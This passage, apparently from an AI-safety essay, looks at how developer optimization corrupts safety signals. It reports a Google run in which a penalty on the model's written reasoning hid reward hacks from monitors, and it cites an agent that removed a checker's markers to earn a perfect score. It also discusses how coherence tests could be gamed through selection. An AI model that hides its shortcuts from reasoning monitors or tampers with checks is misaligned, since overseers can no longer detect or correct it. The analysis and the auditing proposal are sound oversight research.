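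Anthropic's redactions leave readers little way to settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Even full disclosure might not have given a clear answer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about what it showed. A yes-or-no threshold works badly when the estimate is 1.97 and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Thresholds for selection would have the same problem, so companies should publish their measurements with the uncertainty, not just whether they crossed a threshold.

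Crossing Anthropic's threshold would be weak evidence about coherence, because a laboratory can double its pace of progress without making any more choices between candidates. Conversely, agents could put scaffolds through fifty rounds of strict selection a year while the underlying models improved at their old pace.

Some of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold would be more informative than the threshold itself. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI analyze them for problems, such as training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. It also plans to assess Claude's behavioral patterns systematically. If the logs included each candidate's parent, its scores and whether it was selected, and if Anthropic kept the rejected candidates long enough to test them, it could run the sibling comparison on its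 own models.

### When developers optimize a sign

A sign is useful only while nobody is optimizing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that demonstrated this, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Many developers read this reasoning for early warnings of reward hacking, since models often mention a shortcut before they take it.

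*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report for a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while vocabulary related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that happened without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If hacks as a whole also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

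A similar run at Google supports the penalty as the cause. In that run the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed about constant throughout training. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but the direction fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that a checking program relied on.

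Tests of coherence would be at least as vulnerable. If a developer rewarded a model for ranking outcomes the same way under different wordings, the model might only learn to recognize the test and repeat its earlier answers. Selection could have the same effect without any training on the test. A laboratory that used the score to choose among ten candidates every week would be selecting for higher scores about fifty times a year.

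The score could also come to understate a lineage's coherence. A developer worried about coherent agents might penalize models for stating consistent long-term goals. As with Google's penalty, the statements could become rarer, lowering the score, while the behavior continued.

To guard against both errors, a developer could use some of its coherence tests in training and in choosing candidates, and have an outside auditor run the rest. The auditor would hide its questions and scores from anyone who builds models, including AI researchers with access to the company's files. Its tests should cover the model's actions as well as its answers. If scores rose on the developer's tests but not on the auditor's, the developer would know its own tests had stopped measuring coherence. The auditor would have to replace its questions from time to time, because even a pass or fail result gives developers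 something to select on if they receive it fifty times a year.
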